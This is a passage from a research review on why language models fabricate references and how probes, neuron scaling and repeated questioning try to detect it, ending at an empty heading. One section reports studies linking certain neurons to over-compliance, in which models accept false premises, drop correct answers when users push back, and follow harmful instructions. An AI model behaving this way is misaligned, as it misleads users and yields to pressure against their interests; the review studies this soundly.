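Several studies thus find a gap between what a model's hidden states contain and what the model does. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the components that produce this gap, arguing that earlier work detected signals in the hidden states but did not identify the parts of the model that turn them into a decision.

Those parts may differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, which answers unless something makes it decline. It refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and an obscure subject alone did not make it refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal is therefore probably a result of how Anthropic trained it, and there is no reason to expect it in every assistant.

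## Whether hidden states separate recalled from fabricated references

The Bielik study found that probes can distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in models that answer confidently about both. References that the model wrote itself are harder to classify. Probes trained on citations score well above chance, but it is unclear how much of their success comes from what the model has stored rather than from the wording of the citation.

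### How to build a citation probe

The most detailed citation probes come from the experiment in which nine models wrote 108,000 references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) labelled each field in Qwen2.5-32B's references as right or wrong, using the database and web checks. Two human experts reviewed 200 labels from the whole experiment and agreed with 93% of them.

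The researchers then wrote out each reference as plain text, with tags marking the start and end of the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and ran Qwen2.5-32B on that text. They used the tags to identify the tokens in each field, saved the hidden state for each of those tokens, and gave it the field's label.

The probe is a logistic regression, which computes

P(field is wrong) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

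Each h is one number in the hidden state, each w is a weight the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each field at each layer, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

A more flexible classifier might score higher, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that the classifier could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. The added flexibility may also be unnecessary. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared hidden states for paired correct and hallucinated examples in three models with about 7 billion parameters. The two groups differed almost entirely along a single direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve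 more complicated designs.

If references are split randomly between training and testing, a probe could score well just by recognising the topic, because Qwen2.5-32B got nearly all titles right on some topics and almost none on others. Chen and colleagues therefore kept all the references on a topic together, using 80% of topics for training and 20% for testing.

Splitting by topic doesn't keep every repeated reference out of the test data, because some of the fifty topics overlap. Self-supervised learning appears in two of them, and so do adversarial attacks. A famous paper could turn up under both topics and end up in both the training and test data. Splitting by cited work as well as by topic would prevent this.

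### Different signals for different fields

The probes worked for all five fields, but how the score changed from layer to layer depended on the field.

| Field | AUROC across the 64 layers |
|---|---|
| Authors | Lowest at layer 8 (0.892), highest at layer 46 (0.935) |
| Title | Highest at the last layer (0.888) |
| DOI | Roughly constant, at about 0.878 |
| Venue | Roughly constant, at about 0.824 |
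| Year | Highest at layer 2 (0.830), then falling to 0.790 by layer 62 |

Chen and colleagues also tested each probe on the other fields, where it scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 on its own field. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

The result is good evidence that these probes did not find one general signal of fabrication. If they had, a probe trained on authors should have worked on titles too, especially since errors in different fields of a reference tend to occur together.

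Poor transfer between fields is weaker evidence that no general signal exists. A probe uses whatever best separates right from wrong in its training data, and what works for author names may have no counterpart in years. A fairer test would train a single probe on four fields and try it on the fifth. How well probes transfer also depends on the model. In Mistral-Small-24B, an open model from Mistral, the probes worked within each field and transferred noticeably better to the others.

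The order of the fields may help explain some of the differences, including why the author probe does best. The title comes first in the tagged text, and a hidden state can only contain information from its own token and earlier ones. The title probe can therefore use only the title, while the author probe can also use whether the names fit the title. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the order.

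Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's error is already determined before it writes anything. Their probes can't show this because they read the tokens of a finished field, when the wrong name or year is already in the text.

### How much is surface wording

In all five fields, the scores are already high at layer 2, dip between layers 6 and 10, and diverge by field only after that. After two of 64 layers, a hidden state mostly reflects its token and the tokens close to it. Geva and colleagues found that recalling a fact takes more layers than that.

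An early signal therefore probably reflects wording. If a model that doesn't know a year usually guesses one of a few recent ones, a probe can learn that those years are often wrong. If the model fills unknown author lists with common surnames, a probe can learn to associate "Smith" with fabrication. Both probes would work on new references from the same model, but neither would reveal anything about what the model had stored.

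If the probes rely on surface wording, that would also explain why they don't transfer between the fields of a reference. For example, a probe that has learned which years a model overuses can't use that to judge author lists.

Chen and colleagues do not report the obvious control, a classifier that sees only the text of the same references. Such a classifier might score roughly as well as the probes, since Naser's text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, which is in the same range as theirs. The comparison is loose because Naser used different models and a different definition of an error.

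The author score rises from 0.892 to 0.935 through the middle layers, which closes about 40% of the gap to a perfect score. This rise is harder to attribute to wording. Something the model computes between layers 8 and 46 seems to help separate correct author lists from incorrect ones. The signal for publication years only weakens across the same layers.

Research on other kinds of error shows how misleading results can be without a text-only control. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined popular test collections that come with prepared correct and incorrect answers. On one of them, a word-similarity measure with no access to any model scored 0.98. One of their probes scored 0.96 on the prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

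Their detailed figures need some caution, because they give the word measure's score on another collection as about 0.5 in one place and 0.77 in another. Their reference list also names the wrong co-authors for the study of Gemma 2 by Ferrando and colleagues. Their general point is still sound, but it applies less to citation probes than to most other probes, because the models wrote the citations themselves and all the citations have the same format.

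*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes a more direct comparison, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The model's hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a gain within the noise. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up, where they beat word frequencies by 7.4 points.

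### A general truth probe fails on citations

A probe trained without citations might not learn their wording. Naboulsi tried this with Tülu-3-8B, the final version of the smaller Llama model in the post-training study.

Naboulsi trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements built from two sets of general-knowledge and science questions, with one true and one false statement for each question. Naboulsi chose layer 14 using other statements of the same kind. At that layer, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.947.

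Naboulsi then tested the probe on 4,587 citations that Tülu-3-8B had written, 2,363 of them fabricated and 2,224 real. The probe's input was the average of the hidden states over each citation's tokens, with the original prompt still in context. It scored 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. No other layer scored above 0.528.

A score below 0.5 could mean that the probe detected the difference but reversed true and false. To check, Naboulsi trained twenty more probes on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled. Their scores on citations ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, and 30% of them were at least as far from 0.5 as the truth probe's score, so the truth probe did no better or worse than probes trained on shuffled labels.

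A probe trained on citations did far better, scoring 0.886. Naboulsi trained it on half of the citations and tested it on the other half, with no question appearing in both.

Some questions are harder than others, and a probe might detect the difficulty of the question instead of the fabrication. Naboulsi estimated difficulty from how often the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had cited anything in its four answers to the question, using the formula

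log((k + ½) / (4 + 1))

where k is the number of answers with a citation. A second probe learned to predict this number from the same hidden states. As a detector of fabricated citations, it scored only 0.522. On obscure and non-existent works alone, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

These results rule out this measure of difficulty, but it is a poor one. Base models rarely cite anything and often don't answer the question, so k probably depends more on how a question is phrased than on how hard it is.

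Two other explanations remain open, because the hidden states come from the full conversation and may carry information about the question as well as the citation. A probe could learn that questions about non-existent works lead to fabricated citations. It could also learn to recognise the prompts that asked for at least two citations, which greatly increased fabrication. Repeating the test with a single prompt and only obscure works would rule out both.

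Naboulsi concludes only that a simple probe can find a signal in Tülu-3-8B that correlates with fabrication, and explicitly does not claim that the model represents or knows that a citation is fake. The truth probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks such a representation either, because a probe trained on true and false statements may miss a signal that exists. Naboulsi had planned to test a 70-billion-parameter model but ran out of money for computing, and had to run even the smaller model in compressed form.

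### Recall is not truth

Even a probe that is unaffected by wording may detect only whether the model used stored knowledge, and a model can use stored knowledge and still be wrong.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A model that has stored nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland, simply because Portland is a city. The paper calls this error *unassociated*. If a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is *associated*, because the model has drawn on a strong, real association between Obama and Chicago.

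In one study, Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 factual statements, 3,506 correctly and 8,787 incorrectly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked information about the subject from reaching the point where the model writes the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. They counted an error as associated if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. By this test, 1,406 of the errors (16%) were associated.

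The researchers then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
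| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every method found unassociated errors easily, but none found associated errors reliably. Mistral 7B gave similar results. Training a model to decline also worked less well for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

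The sorting method somewhat exaggerates this contrast. The researchers defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe that looks for such dependence is bound to separate them from correct answers poorly. They acknowledge this for the attention results. But the errors occur regardless of the definition, and one in six is too many to ignore. The score of 0.69 is also consistent with a weak signal of truth, which is presumably why the researchers wrote in their title that hidden states "mainly" reflect recall.

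Blended references look like associated errors. GPT-4.1's invented article on RFM analysis combined real co-authors, a real journal and the opening of a real title. Each of these parts is related to the topic or to the other parts. A probe that detects recall would probably classify the surnames and the journal as recalled, and flag at most the page numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false attribution of a paper to Andrej Karpathy is an even clearer example, because both Karpathy and the paper are real and famous.

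Such references get into print. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses 100 fabricated citations that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Some have placeholder authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", while others combine fields from several real papers. If the objection is right, a probe should catch the citations with placeholder authors far more often than those that combine real papers. Nobody has published this comparison.

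The good overall scores of citation probes don't answer the objection, because they can hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose that citations had the same mix of errors as these factual statements, and that a probe scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. Its overall score would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

which is about what Naboulsi found. The mix for citations is unknown, and the agreement may be a coincidence, but a probe with this score could still perform poorly on one fabrication in six.

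Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Associated errors made up about 1% of all answers about the least viewed subjects and 14% about the most viewed, where they were nearly a third of all errors. For citations, this suggests that probes will do worst on fabrications built around famous authors and papers, which probably also do the most harm because readers are most likely to believe them.

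### Why a model's own inventions are harder to detect

Probes on names in a prompt often score 0.99, and probes on a model's own output usually score about 0.1 lower. One reason is that researchers invent names such as "Turquoise Submarine" without regard to their probability under the model, while the software that generates the model's output picks each token from those to which the model assigns a high probability. Improbable combinations would rarely appear in that output, so the invented names that do appear are already fairly probable under the model.

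Under Guo and Li's theorem, some false items get exactly the same confidence as real ones, which supports the same conclusion. A random false reference will seldom be one of these items, but a false reference that the model itself produces is much more likely to be.

The two tasks also differ in what a probe has to detect. An invented name in a prompt is itself unfamiliar, and the whole name is there before the model starts to answer. A blended reference may consist entirely of familiar parts, so the error is in how they are combined and appears only gradually as the model writes. When GPT-4.1 had written "RFM and CLV: Using", it had reproduced the opening of a real title, so there was nothing false yet for a probe to detect.

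Finally, studies of names often compare world-famous people with invented ones. Most of the papers a model cites fall between these extremes, because the model has stored the title but not the page numbers. A probe that measures familiarity therefore has no clear threshold for separating recalled references from fabricated ones.

### Catching inventions as the model writes

A fabricated detail could still be detectable as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect invented entities, such as people, dates, organisations and citations, by scoring every token as the model generates it.

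Five open models wrote long, detailed answers, and about 1,000 of the prompts asked for references throughout the text. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The entities included short citations such as "Fama, 1970" and a journal's name with its volume and page numbers.

Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The researchers therefore scored each entity by its highest-scoring token and trained the probe partly on that score. This suits references, which may have a correct surname but an invented page range.

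The table compares a linear probe with a version that also trains *adapters*, which are small additions to the model's own weights. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B on prompts about medicine, law, biographies and research topics with citations. The last column is the share of invented entities each method caught when allowed to flag 10% of the genuine ones.

| Method | AUROC | Invented entities caught |
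|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.73 | 34% |
| Variation in meaning between repeated attempts | 0.68 | 29% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.93 | 78% |

If the best probe did as well on references as on entities in general, then in a list of twenty references, four of them invented, it would on average catch about three of the invented ones and wrongly flag one or two of the others. Whether it would do as well is uncertain because the researchers give no separate score for citations, though they found broadly similar scores for people, dates, organisations and other common types.

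Errors in the labels limit what these scores can show. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in accurate text, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be correct, and some of its apparent successes may only match the labelling system's errors.

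Obeso and colleagues ran text written by one model through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The scores were usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. The second model has no record of how the first produced a name, so most of what the probe detects must be available to any reader with enough knowledge. *Grounding Probes* relies on the same idea, using a separate "observer" model to check answers that another model based on a supplied passage.

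The signal is still unlikely to come from wording alone. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, and text written by larger models was harder to check. Both results would follow if a probe relies on facts learned by the model reading the text, since a small model can't confirm facts it never learned. But the larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

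A successful citation probe may therefore be detecting that a finished name, title or year doesn't match anything the reading model has stored, rather than detecting the act of making something up. Such a probe would be useful, but it would miss fabricated references whose parts all match something.

Obeso and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method, which mainly targets entities that are wrong in themselves. A phrase such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though everything it names is real. Their labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases.

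They also used the probe to interrupt Llama 3.3 70B as it answered a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, the model replaced its answer with an admission of ignorance. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of the questions instead of 76%. Measured against all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to about 9%, but correct ones also fell from 21% to 10%, a trade-off the researchers consider impractical.

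Training the adapters sometimes made the model's answers more cautious about references, an unplanned effect that appeared when the researchers did little to keep its behaviour unchanged. Asked about collagen for arthritis, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B listed studies with volume and page numbers. The version with adapters began its list with an author and a year, followed by a statement that it couldn't find the study. This is one of a few chosen examples, but it suggests that training a model to detect fabrications can also affect whether its answers disclose them.

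### Memory or supplied text

It is often unclear whether a model with search copied a detail from a page or wrote it from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't tell, because they had no access to the models' internals. With an open model, a probe on the hidden states might distinguish the two.

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained such a probe on passages from Wikipedia. They first checked which names each of three models could supply without the passage. If the model knew a name, they deleted it from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise they left it in, so that the model had to copy it. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

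They scored the probes by F1, which combines how many of a probe's detections are correct with how many cases it finds. The best probes reached 0.95 to 0.96, depending on the model. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also trained classifiers on the text alone. These reached only 0.65 to 0.68, so the hidden states added a great deal to the clues in the wording.

The researchers also checked that the probe didn't simply respond to the presence of a passage. When they paired a question the model could answer with an irrelevant passage, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. In a harder test, they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage. The accuracy of a linear probe fell to 0.724, and that of a more flexible probe fell to 0.541, close to chance. The flexible probe had apparently learned to detect repeated words, which supports the preference for simple probes.

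Knowing whether an answer came from the model's memory or from a passage helps predict errors. The model was up to about 70% more likely to be wrong when it needed its memory but relied on a misleading passage, and about 30% more likely when it needed the passage but relied on memory. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the right source.

For references, the probe could flag a page number that a model had not taken from its search results, so that a program could look it up. It couldn't distinguish a recalled number from a guessed one. Boer and colleagues trained the memory category only on names that the model knew, so their data contain no examples of guessed details.

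## What happens when neurons linked to fabrication are turned up or down

A probe can show that a model's internal activity differs between correct and fabricated references, but not that this difference affects what the model writes. The difference could instead be a by-product of fabrication or a response to words already written.

To find out whether some activity is a cause, researchers change it while the model is writing and check whether the references change too. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B, the model they had used for their field probes. They worked with single *neurons*, the smallest units of the feed-forward layers. Each of the model's 64 feed-forward layers turns a hidden state into 27,648 numbers called *activations*, one for each neuron. The layer's output is the sum

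y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is that neuron's fixed list of weights. Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of chosen neurons by a factor β:

new a = β × a

A β of 0 switches a neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 4 makes its contribution four times as large. If a group of neurons helps cause fabrication, turning it up should produce more errors and turning it down fewer.

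But almost any disturbance can make a model worse. Huang's (2026) survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore recommends comparing each intervention with a random one of the same size.

### Choosing the neurons

A neuron with a large activation may still have little effect, because its weights may be tiny. Chen and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT, which compares the size of a neuron's contribution with the size of the layer's whole output:

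CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. If a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and weights of length 2, and the layer's output has length 20, its CETT is 0.5 × 2 / 20 = 0.05. The neurons' contributions point in different directions and partly cancel, so the scores in a layer usually add up to more than 1 and are only loosely "shares" of the output.

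Chen and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the tokens in each field of each reference, which gave 64 × 27,648 = 1,769,472 numbers per field. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the field was wrong, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to exactly zero.

Because there were far more neurons than references, a single regression could easily pick some neurons by luck. The researchers therefore repeated it on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons that it picked in more than 60% of the runs and that were more active when the field was wrong. That left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

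No neuron passed the threshold when the whole procedure was repeated with shuffled labels, so luck can't explain the selection. But a neuron that responds only to surnames the model overuses would pass all these checks, so wording could still explain it, as with the probes.

The positions of the neurons only partly match the probe results. About 60% of the author neurons are in the middle third of the layers, where the author probe also improved. The year probe worked best at layer 2, but nearly half of the year neurons are in the last third of the layers.

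### How the references changed

The researchers then had the model write new references on ten topics in two citation styles, five at a time, which gave about 100 references per setting. The table shows how often each field was correct when they scaled that field's neurons. The last column shows the results when they switched off randomly chosen neurons instead.

| Field | Off (β = 0) | Half | Unchanged | Double | Fourfold | Random neurons off |
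|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 82.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 23.7% | 24.2% | 17.5% | 13.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 46.5% | 44.3% | 48.5% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 35.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 55.2% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, from 74 correct titles out of 97 to 82 out of 99. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy by 6.2 points, from 17 correct author lists out of 97 to 23 out of 97. With samples this small, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance alone could easily produce gains this large.

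Interventions on the neurons for other fields caused shifts of the same size. When the researchers amplified the DOI neurons fourfold, author accuracy rose to 23.7%, the same as when they switched off the author neurons. Year accuracy rose by 9 points in the same test, and the theory predicts neither change.

For the other three fields, turning off the field's own neurons raised the score by 0.6 points for DOIs but lowered it by 2.0 for years and 6.1 for venues. The average change across all five fields was a gain of about 1 point.

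Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the comparison with random neurons. On average, fields were correct 8.6 points more often with the chosen neurons off than with random ones off, but mostly because switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points. The comparison suggests that the model can do without the chosen neurons, which is a weaker claim than that they cause errors.

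It is surprising that changing random neurons did so much harm. Even the largest of the five groups has only 224 neurons, about one in 8,000, yet changing a random group of that size lowered title accuracy by 16 points. This may be because the model always picked the most probable token, so a slight disturbance could make it name a different paper. If the test is that sensitive, a gain of six points is even weaker evidence.

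The statistical test can't settle the matter, because it treats the five fields as its only five observations. It is a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction and rank of each difference. If all five differences go the predicted way, the result is

p = 1/2⁵ ≈ 0.031

and no lower value is possible. Fourfold amplification reached this limit. For the comparison with random neurons, the researchers set venue aside as a tie, which left four fields and a lowest possible value of 1/2⁴ = 0.0625. They report 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four fields, the test could not have passed that threshold however large the gains were.

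### Whether strong amplification simply damages the model

Fourfold amplification cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, a drop far too large to be chance. The drop was sudden, as twofold amplification had lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Every other field also became much less accurate at fourfold. The model wrote fewer references (the percentages fit a total of 85), and none of their author lists and only 2.4% of their DOIs were correct.

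Amplifying any few hundred neurons far beyond their normal range might make a model fail in this way. Chen and colleagues can't exclude this because they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. They did check that 99% of the outputs still had the required data format, which rules out a complete breakdown. But a model that could no longer recall facts reliably could still produce the format, since the format is much easier to learn.

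The collapse of the other fields is weaker evidence of general damage than it seems. If the title is invented, the authors and DOI have no real record to match, so an error in the title alone can make the whole reference wrong.

The DOI neurons provide the best evidence for a specific effect. Amplifying them fourfold lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points, while accuracy improved for all four other fields. The year neurons were also fairly specific, because amplifying them lowered accuracy more for years than for any other field. But amplifying the author neurons lowered accuracy by 17 points for venues and 15 for years, compared with 9 for authors. Amplifying the venue neurons lowered accuracy by 21 points for DOIs and only 10 for venues.

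The experiment makes it likely that some of these neurons influence the details of a reference. It is much weaker evidence that they cause fabrication when the model runs normally. A fairer test would amplify random neurons from the same layers with similar CETT scores and use many more topics.

### Neurons linked to wrong answers in general

The method builds on *H-Neurons*, in which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict wrong answers to factual questions in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. This removed answers that were wrong only because of an unlucky choice of token.

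The researchers used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated the answer in each response. They then fitted a sparse regression on CETT scores to separate the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses and filler such as "The answer is". The regression selected between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons, which the researchers call *H-neurons*.

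On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The classifiers using these neurons also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", five of the six did well, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time, less often than the one using random neurons.

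Gao and colleagues suspected that these neurons have less to do with facts than with a general tendency to give users what they ask for, which they call *over-compliance*. They scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- adopting false information from the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
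- following harmful instructions

All four generally increased as the researchers turned the neurons up, though not steadily in every model.

This may help explain fabricated references. The models in Naboulsi's study fabricated far more often when asked for citations, as one would expect if pressure to comply drives fabrication. But Gao and colleagues did not test references. They also report no comparison with scaling random neurons, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in general.

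In their published interventions on H-neurons, Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not errors on factual questions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that suppressing these neurons reduces such errors. Gao and colleagues conclude that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control."

Later studies tested factual accuracy directly and found almost no benefit. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B. Nine neurons were enough to detect wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but switching them off lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%.

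In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched off such neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Tripling the neurons' activity made as little difference. Neurons chosen for one subject also detected errors poorly in others, with an average AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.78 within the same subject.

One reason may be that many other neurons carry the same signal. In three Gemma 3 4B experiments, 19 of the 22 neurons selected by Cavus and colleagues were strongly correlated with neurons their regression had left out. A sparse regression tends to pick one neuron almost arbitrarily from a correlated group, so switching it off leaves the others active. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that 500 random neurons from the best layer could be used to detect wrong medical answers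 about as well as the best probe. Changing the neurons most associated with errors affected the answers no more reliably than changing random ones.

Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating their regressions and favouring the neurons that were picked consistently. Each of those neurons may still represent a larger cluster. If so, switching off only these neurons would understate the whole cluster's influence, and the small gains for titles and authors wouldn't show that the signal is unimportant.

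### Whether these neurons come from pretraining

Gao and colleagues also tested whether H-neurons appear before post-training. They applied the classifiers they had trained on the assistants, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still separated right from wrong answers well above chance in all six models, with AUROCs above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. Post-training also changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others, although in several models the difference was small.

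This is good evidence that the signal exists before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. It is consistent with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that base models already have features for known and unknown names. The result doesn't show that the neurons already make a base model compliant, because the researchers scaled them only in the assistants. Post-training could leave a neuron's weights almost untouched and still change how later layers use its output.

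### What turning neurons down cannot do

Even a perfect intervention of this kind could not supply a detail that the model never stored. Suppose that a model has stored a share s of the details a task requires, that it retrieves a stored detail with probability r, and that its guesses are right with probability g. Then

share correct = s × r + (1 − s) × g

Suppose a model has stored 30% of the details it needs for its references, recalls 60% of those, and has a 2% chance of correctly guessing each detail it hasn't stored. It would get about 19% of the details right. Turning down neurons that interfere with recall could at best let it recall everything it has stored, which would raise the total to about 31%. It would still have to guess the other 70% of the details, and the chance of guessing an arXiv serial number correctly is close to zero.

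Experiments that push a model towards "correct" in general face the same limit. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found the direction that separates right from wrong trivia answers in each of seven models and steered along it at six strengths. No wrong answer became right. They changed only one layer at one position, so the intervention may have been too narrow. But they used the same direction for every question, so it could not contain the answer to any particular question.

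*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports better results for a task in which the model answered from supplied documents and sometimes cited one wrongly or left out a citation. Turning down the components responsible for citing removed 9 of 13 wrong citations, and turning up related components restored more than 90% of the missing ones. The model only had to decide whether to cite a document, not recall what the document was.

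Qwen2.5-32B chose which papers to cite when it wrote references from memory. Any gain in accuracy from switching off some neurons could therefore also have come from naming more famous papers, whose details it had stored, without better recall of any paper. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same titles with the neurons on and off, and asking only for the authors.

An intervention could still help by making a model decline to answer when it has nothing to recall, as steering the features for unknown names did in Gemma 2. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the model declined, and their prompts required a fixed format with a place for every field. With the author neurons switched off, the model still got about three quarters of its author lists wrong.

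## Testing a reference by questioning the model that wrote it

Probes and interventions require access to a model's hidden states, which companies don't provide for the leading chatbots. But anyone can ask a chatbot questions, and its answers may expose a fabricated reference. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They took the idea from detectives, who interview people separately and ask open questions to see whether their accounts agree.

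A *direct question* asks the model whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues used three versions. The first contained only the question, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also listed other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of answers containing "yes".

An *indirect question* asks who wrote the work. The model answered it three times, in separate conversations so that it couldn't copy an earlier answer. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and estimated how far the names overlapped, from 0% to 100%, and the average of these estimates was the score. An answer that wasn't a list of authors counted as no overlap.

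The researchers tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model wrote 1,000 titles, five on each of 200 computer science topics. The researchers searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

Four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels for GPT-4, and each agreed with at least 99. The labels for ChatGPT look less reliable. Among 30 of the ChatGPT titles labeled real based on Bing searches, four matched only part of a longer title or a similar headline. For example, "Linear logic and its applications" was labeled real because it is part of "Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications".

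For GPT-4, the two kinds of question worked about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.878 for indirect questions and 0.887 for the simplest direct question. Indirect questions worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Averaging both kinds gave the best result for every model, but neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

### A worked example

*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, gives a simple formula for agreement that also works for author lists:

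agreement of two lists = (names in both) / (names in either)

The score is the average over all pairs of lists. The table applies it to a real textbook and an invented survey. The answers about the textbook are made up for illustration, while those about the survey are examples from Agrawal and colleagues.

| Answer | "Database System Concepts" (real) | "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" (invented) |
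|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silberschatz, Korth, Sudarshan | Gelles, Moitra, Sahai |
| 2 | Silberschatz, Korth, Sudarshan | Rao, Yehudayoff |
| 3 | Silberschatz, Korth | Braverman, Garg, Pankratov, Weinstein |

For the textbook, the first two lists agree completely, and each shares two of three names with the last:

(3/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 3 ≈ 0.78

The three lists for the survey have no names in common:

(0/5 + 0/7 + 0/6) / 3 = 0

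The names for the survey are still sensible guesses. Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, for instance, wrote a real book on communication complexity with almost the same title. The model had no stored authors for the survey, so it spread its probability over many researchers in the field and produced different names in each new conversation.

The chance that two independent answers give exactly the same list is

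p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

where each p is the probability of one possible list. If a model gives the right list a probability of 0.9, two answers will match at least 81% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50 lists, they will match only 2% of the time. The formula doesn't include whether any of the lists is correct, so agreement measures how concentrated the model's guesses are. Stored knowledge is one cause of concentrated guesses, but there are others.

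### Where agreement misleads

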